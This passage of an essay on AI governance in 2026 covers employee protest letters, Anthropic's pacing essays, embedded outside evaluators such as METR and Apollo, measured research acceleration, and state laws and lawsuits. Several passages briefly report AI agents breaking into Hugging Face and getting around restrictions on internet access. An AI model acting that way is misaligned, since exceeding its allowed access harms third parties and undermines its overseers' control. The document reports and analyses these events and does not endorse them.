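It may also have affected OpenAI's contract. Altman said the contract restricted the same two uses, and he tightened the wording on surveillance after a public outcry. Many ChatGPT users had switched in protest, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. In Hirschman's terms, these customers' exit helped Anthropic's complaint in a way that its own voice inside the Pentagon could not.

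### The letter and the essay

In July 2026, employees of several AI labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By September, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on Washington to support an international slowdown, according to *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay by the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister.

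On September 12 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", whose title echoes the employees' letter. He asked the industry to improve its models more slowly and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised the same within hours. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among the supporters of a slowdown, and Trump and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, among its opponents.

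The employees may have influenced Amodei, but too much else happened in those two months for anyone to isolate their effect. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic four days before the essay appeared. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* connects the essay to researchers who left the company and spoke out. If that is right, leaving and speaking out quickly achieved what months of internal argument had not, though it worked partly because so many colleagues who stayed were saying the same thing.

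In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in training models for release. It stopped more training in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and then shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to shelve Astra to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. This is the clearest case in 2026 of employees apparently stopping a release by objecting from inside the company. But it came after months of embarrassing break-ins, and the same objections might have failed a year earlier.

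### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

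Anthropic's final terms with METR were better than the first reports suggested. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, and METR can object to these in public. Newer partners get much weaker terms. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, still needs approval to publish.

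OpenAI did not announce its program until November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and gave each different access. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but critics said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four could read the company's internal chat. Apollo's researchers must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees it has not approved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI admitted in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

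The terms still leave evaluators some power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI cannot remove a finding from Apollo's reports merely because it is unfavorable. If Apollo learns something from an employee and can't establish it independently, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish it, but it may tell readers if OpenAI declines to confirm. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but says it plainly falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, matched Anthropic's promise in a few hours but took two months to put a weaker version into practice, so counting matching announcements would overestimate influence.

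Staff who fear for their jobs may also hesitate to speak candidly, leaving evaluators who rely on them with less information. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account.

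On September 29 Trump and six technology companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks companies to work with an external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, but it gave companies a public promise to refer to. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites the accord alongside Amodei's essay. OpenAI also presented its assessments as support for the accord. As Mowshowitz noticed, it did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge, which a weaker agreement can make easier to abandon.

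The day after the signing, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. METR's work at Anthropic soon offered some evidence of how companies respond to such findings.

### What METR found, and what Anthropic did next

METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and thought most of the acceleration came from AI that helped with research, but it cautioned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks. Employees who used the best internal model said it made them about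 12 times as productive. That figure deserves little trust, since programmers in METR's 2025 trial could not tell whether AI was speeding them up.

Anthropic was therefore improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking the industry to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) emphasizes this contrast. Amodei may still have been sincere, because a company can want a shared slowdown and refuse to slow down alone. But the contrast is the best available evidence that a careful company adds to the race, a harm that defenders of participation seldom estimate.

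METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster. His second reason is serious and will apply to nearly any evidence about what makes AI research accelerate, so the public may always have to take evaluators' word on the subject.

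METR also contradicted its host, Anthropic, whose public risk report of August had, in METR's view, understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's policy had probably been passed, but she based this view on reading the policy and METR's report. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

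Five days after METR published its report, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy, defined as AI-assisted research doubling the pace of improvement. An earlier version of the filing said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based the decision on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR may have prompted the change, but McCandlish had said on the day of METR's report that Anthropic was already preparing its own analysis. Anthropic made the admission in a share prospectus, and a company that misleads investors there can face lawsuits, whereas it can revise a safety policy whenever it likes.

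On November 30, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the company's security and its methods for making models behave as intended. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei still rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, but he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

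*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the programmer's newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date and that the company decides for itself when the safety work is finished. It adds that the delay was hardly a new sacrifice, since Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. It accepts that some delay was real, because the prospectus mentioned it. METR's staff could presumably confirm the rest if Anthropic let them publish it.

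The delay is small compared with the acceleration. Even if all progress at Anthropic had stopped for six weeks, which it did not, the remaining 46 weeks of the year at 1.9 times the old pace would still bring about 1.7 times as much progress as a full year used to bring (1.9 × 46/52). Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 probably set the company back more. Amodei said the company gave up a significant part of a lead of several months.

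### Accelerationists in Washington

Accelerationists, by contrast, took part by helping to elect a president. Marc Andreessen backed Trump in 2024, and people from the same circle of investors then took jobs in the White House, including David Sacks as its AI adviser and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day and replaced it with one that favored faster development. The accelerationists soon got the result they wanted, but the Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order before any of them took office.

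The accelerationists had less success with their larger aim of stopping states from passing their own AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Another president can also revoke the orders the accelerationists did win, as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

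By late 2026 the accelerationists' alliance with Trump looked worse. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* mocks them for hurting their own cause, using their insult for people who want to slow technology down. Trump had issued an order that gave the government a somewhat larger role in AI, and the accord followed. Still, the label overstates his change of mind. He opposed Amodei's slowdown, and CNBC reports that he praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". Followers of e/acc have more reason to be troubled by the Pentagon dispute. They distrust central control, and the president they supported used state power to punish a company for setting conditions on its own product.

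### What outsiders have achieved

California's SB 53 is the law that now binds frontier laboratories in the United States most directly. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it as a narrower bill after the veto of SB 1047, with support from advocacy groups including Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, and it bars them from retaliating against whistleblowers. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

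Legislators and campaigners did most of the work on SB 53, and Anthropic's support came late. But the frameworks the law requires closely resemble the policies that Anthropic and others had already written voluntarily. This made the bill easier to pass and limited what it could achieve. A developer has to follow its framework, but it can still change the framework if it explains any major changes. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months after the law took effect.

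California Attorney General Rob Bonta also sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The case depends on an outsider's discovery, because Hugging Face found the intrusion and told OpenAI about it. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If the state wins, a judge could impose conditions that OpenAI could not change on its own.

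Local opponents can win faster. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex land for a huge data center called Project Blue, after residents formed the No Desert Data Center Coalition and packed public meetings. Hardly anyone doubts that their opposition caused the vote. The developer then turned to the county and went ahead with the project. The residents did not stop the data center, but they got it redesigned to need much less water for cooling, which mattered in a desert.

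| Effort | What changed | Who can enforce it | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Most leading laboratories published safety policies | California, as long as the policy stands | METR and the British government |
| Refusal to the Pentagon | Anthropic kept its limits and lost a customer | Nobody, beyond Anthropic | Few |
| Pauses of 2026 | Weeks or months of delay | Nobody | Break-ins, fear of regulation |
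| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders see some internal evidence | Evaluators, through their contracts | Public alarm |
| Accelerationists' access | Looser federal policy | The president, until the next one | Republican dislike of regulation |
| SB 53 | Disclosure and incident reports | California, with fines | The laboratories' own example |
| Tucson's vote | A data center that uses less water | The city, for its own services | Few |

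The cause of an outcome is easiest to establish where a group acted within its own power, as when Anthropic delayed its model or Tucson refused to provide city services. The participation argument depends on a stronger kind of influence, in which a careful company changes what less careful ones do, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

### Who gets to take part

Hoffman wants users to steer AI, and Anthropic relies on experts at the frontier, but neither approach lets the public decide how fast AI should develop. In the Newsweek article *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, the artist and researcher Anaïs Daly (2026) observes that people can have great freedom to choose among the options on a screen but almost no say over which options appear. She proposes that before a school board or public agency signs an AI contract, it should publish in plain language what data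 the system needs and who can switch it off, and give those affected time to object.

B Cavello of the Aspen Institute, a policy organization, wants the public to own some of the means of building AI. In an interview with Mother Jones, Cavello suggested reserving 20% of each data center for public use and supporting open models that communities can adapt. Cavello is less enthusiastic about giving citizens shares in AI companies because, in Cavello's view, people who rely on shares alone accept having no control over how AI develops.

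Landemore and Tang make the more ambitious proposal that a citizens' assembly should help set the pace of frontier AI. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both laboratories and governments. Organizers of such assemblies usually choose members by lottery and have experts brief them before they deliberate and make recommendations.

Landemore and Tang think laboratories and governments are in the position of players in a game called the stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone cooperates, but any of them can catch a hare alone. As in Grace's game at a 50% risk, nobody gains by hunting alone if the others can be trusted to cooperate.

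Trust matters even more when there are many players, and a modest gain in it can change the outcome for everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that each of six laboratories gains 10 points if all six slow down, 4 if it races, and nothing if it slows down while any other races. Slowing down is worthwhile only if a laboratory sees more than a 40% chance that all five rivals will do the same. If it is 80% sure that each rival will slow down, and they decide independently, the chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so it races. At 90% the chance is about 59%, so it slows down.

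Evaluators could supply some of that confidence. But Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators cannot reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government, if the laboratories bring them in and write the thresholds they apply. They want a witness that all sides find credible.

An assembly may not meet that requirement either. Members from China could take part freely only if Beijing allowed it, and Washington would have reason to doubt what they said. Past assemblies have had only as much power as governments gave them. Irish voters legalized abortion in 2018 after an assembly recommended it, but President Macron dropped or weakened many of the French climate convention's proposals after promising to pass them on unfiltered. The stag hunt also assumes that every player wants the stag. Huang and Trump say they don't want a slowdown, and if even one important player means it, better information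 will only confirm the others' fears. The players would then need enforceable rules, which an assembly could recommend but not impose.

### What would have happened anyway

In most of the cases that had a lasting effect, insiders and outsiders needed each other. The laboratories wrote safety policies, and legislators made them follow those policies. METR could measure Anthropic's acceleration only because the company gave it access, and it could contradict the company's risk report because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work. Outsiders also make objections inside a company more effective. A researcher who objects to a release has a stronger position when her managers know that a regulator, reporter or departing colleague may raise the same objection in public.

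This dependence makes it hard to divide the credit for decisions such as OpenAI's acceptance of embedded assessors. According to ITPro, political pressure forced the company to accept them, while Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. Altman's wish to match Anthropic could also explain the decision, and the announcement is consistent with all three explanations.

Amodei says Anthropic influences its rivals through hiring. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but points out that candidates may name a practice just to please Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals. He also doubts that the method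 justifies racing, because a company could set the same example from second place. Competitors' hiring records might show whether Amodei is right, but they are private.

Nobody can test what would have happened since 2021 without Anthropic. OpenAI might have faced less competition and moved more slowly, or it might have had fewer examples of caution to copy. The participation argument depends on which effect would have been larger, and the public record contains no direct measurement of either. Some of the most important successes may also be invisible, such as a dangerous model that an employee persuaded a company not to train, or a data center that nobody proposed because the last one had met too much resistance. More evidence about OpenAI may emerge if California's lawsuit goes ahead, because the state can then demand internal messages from the summer of 2026. These may show who argued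 for the pauses and what persuaded the company to agree.
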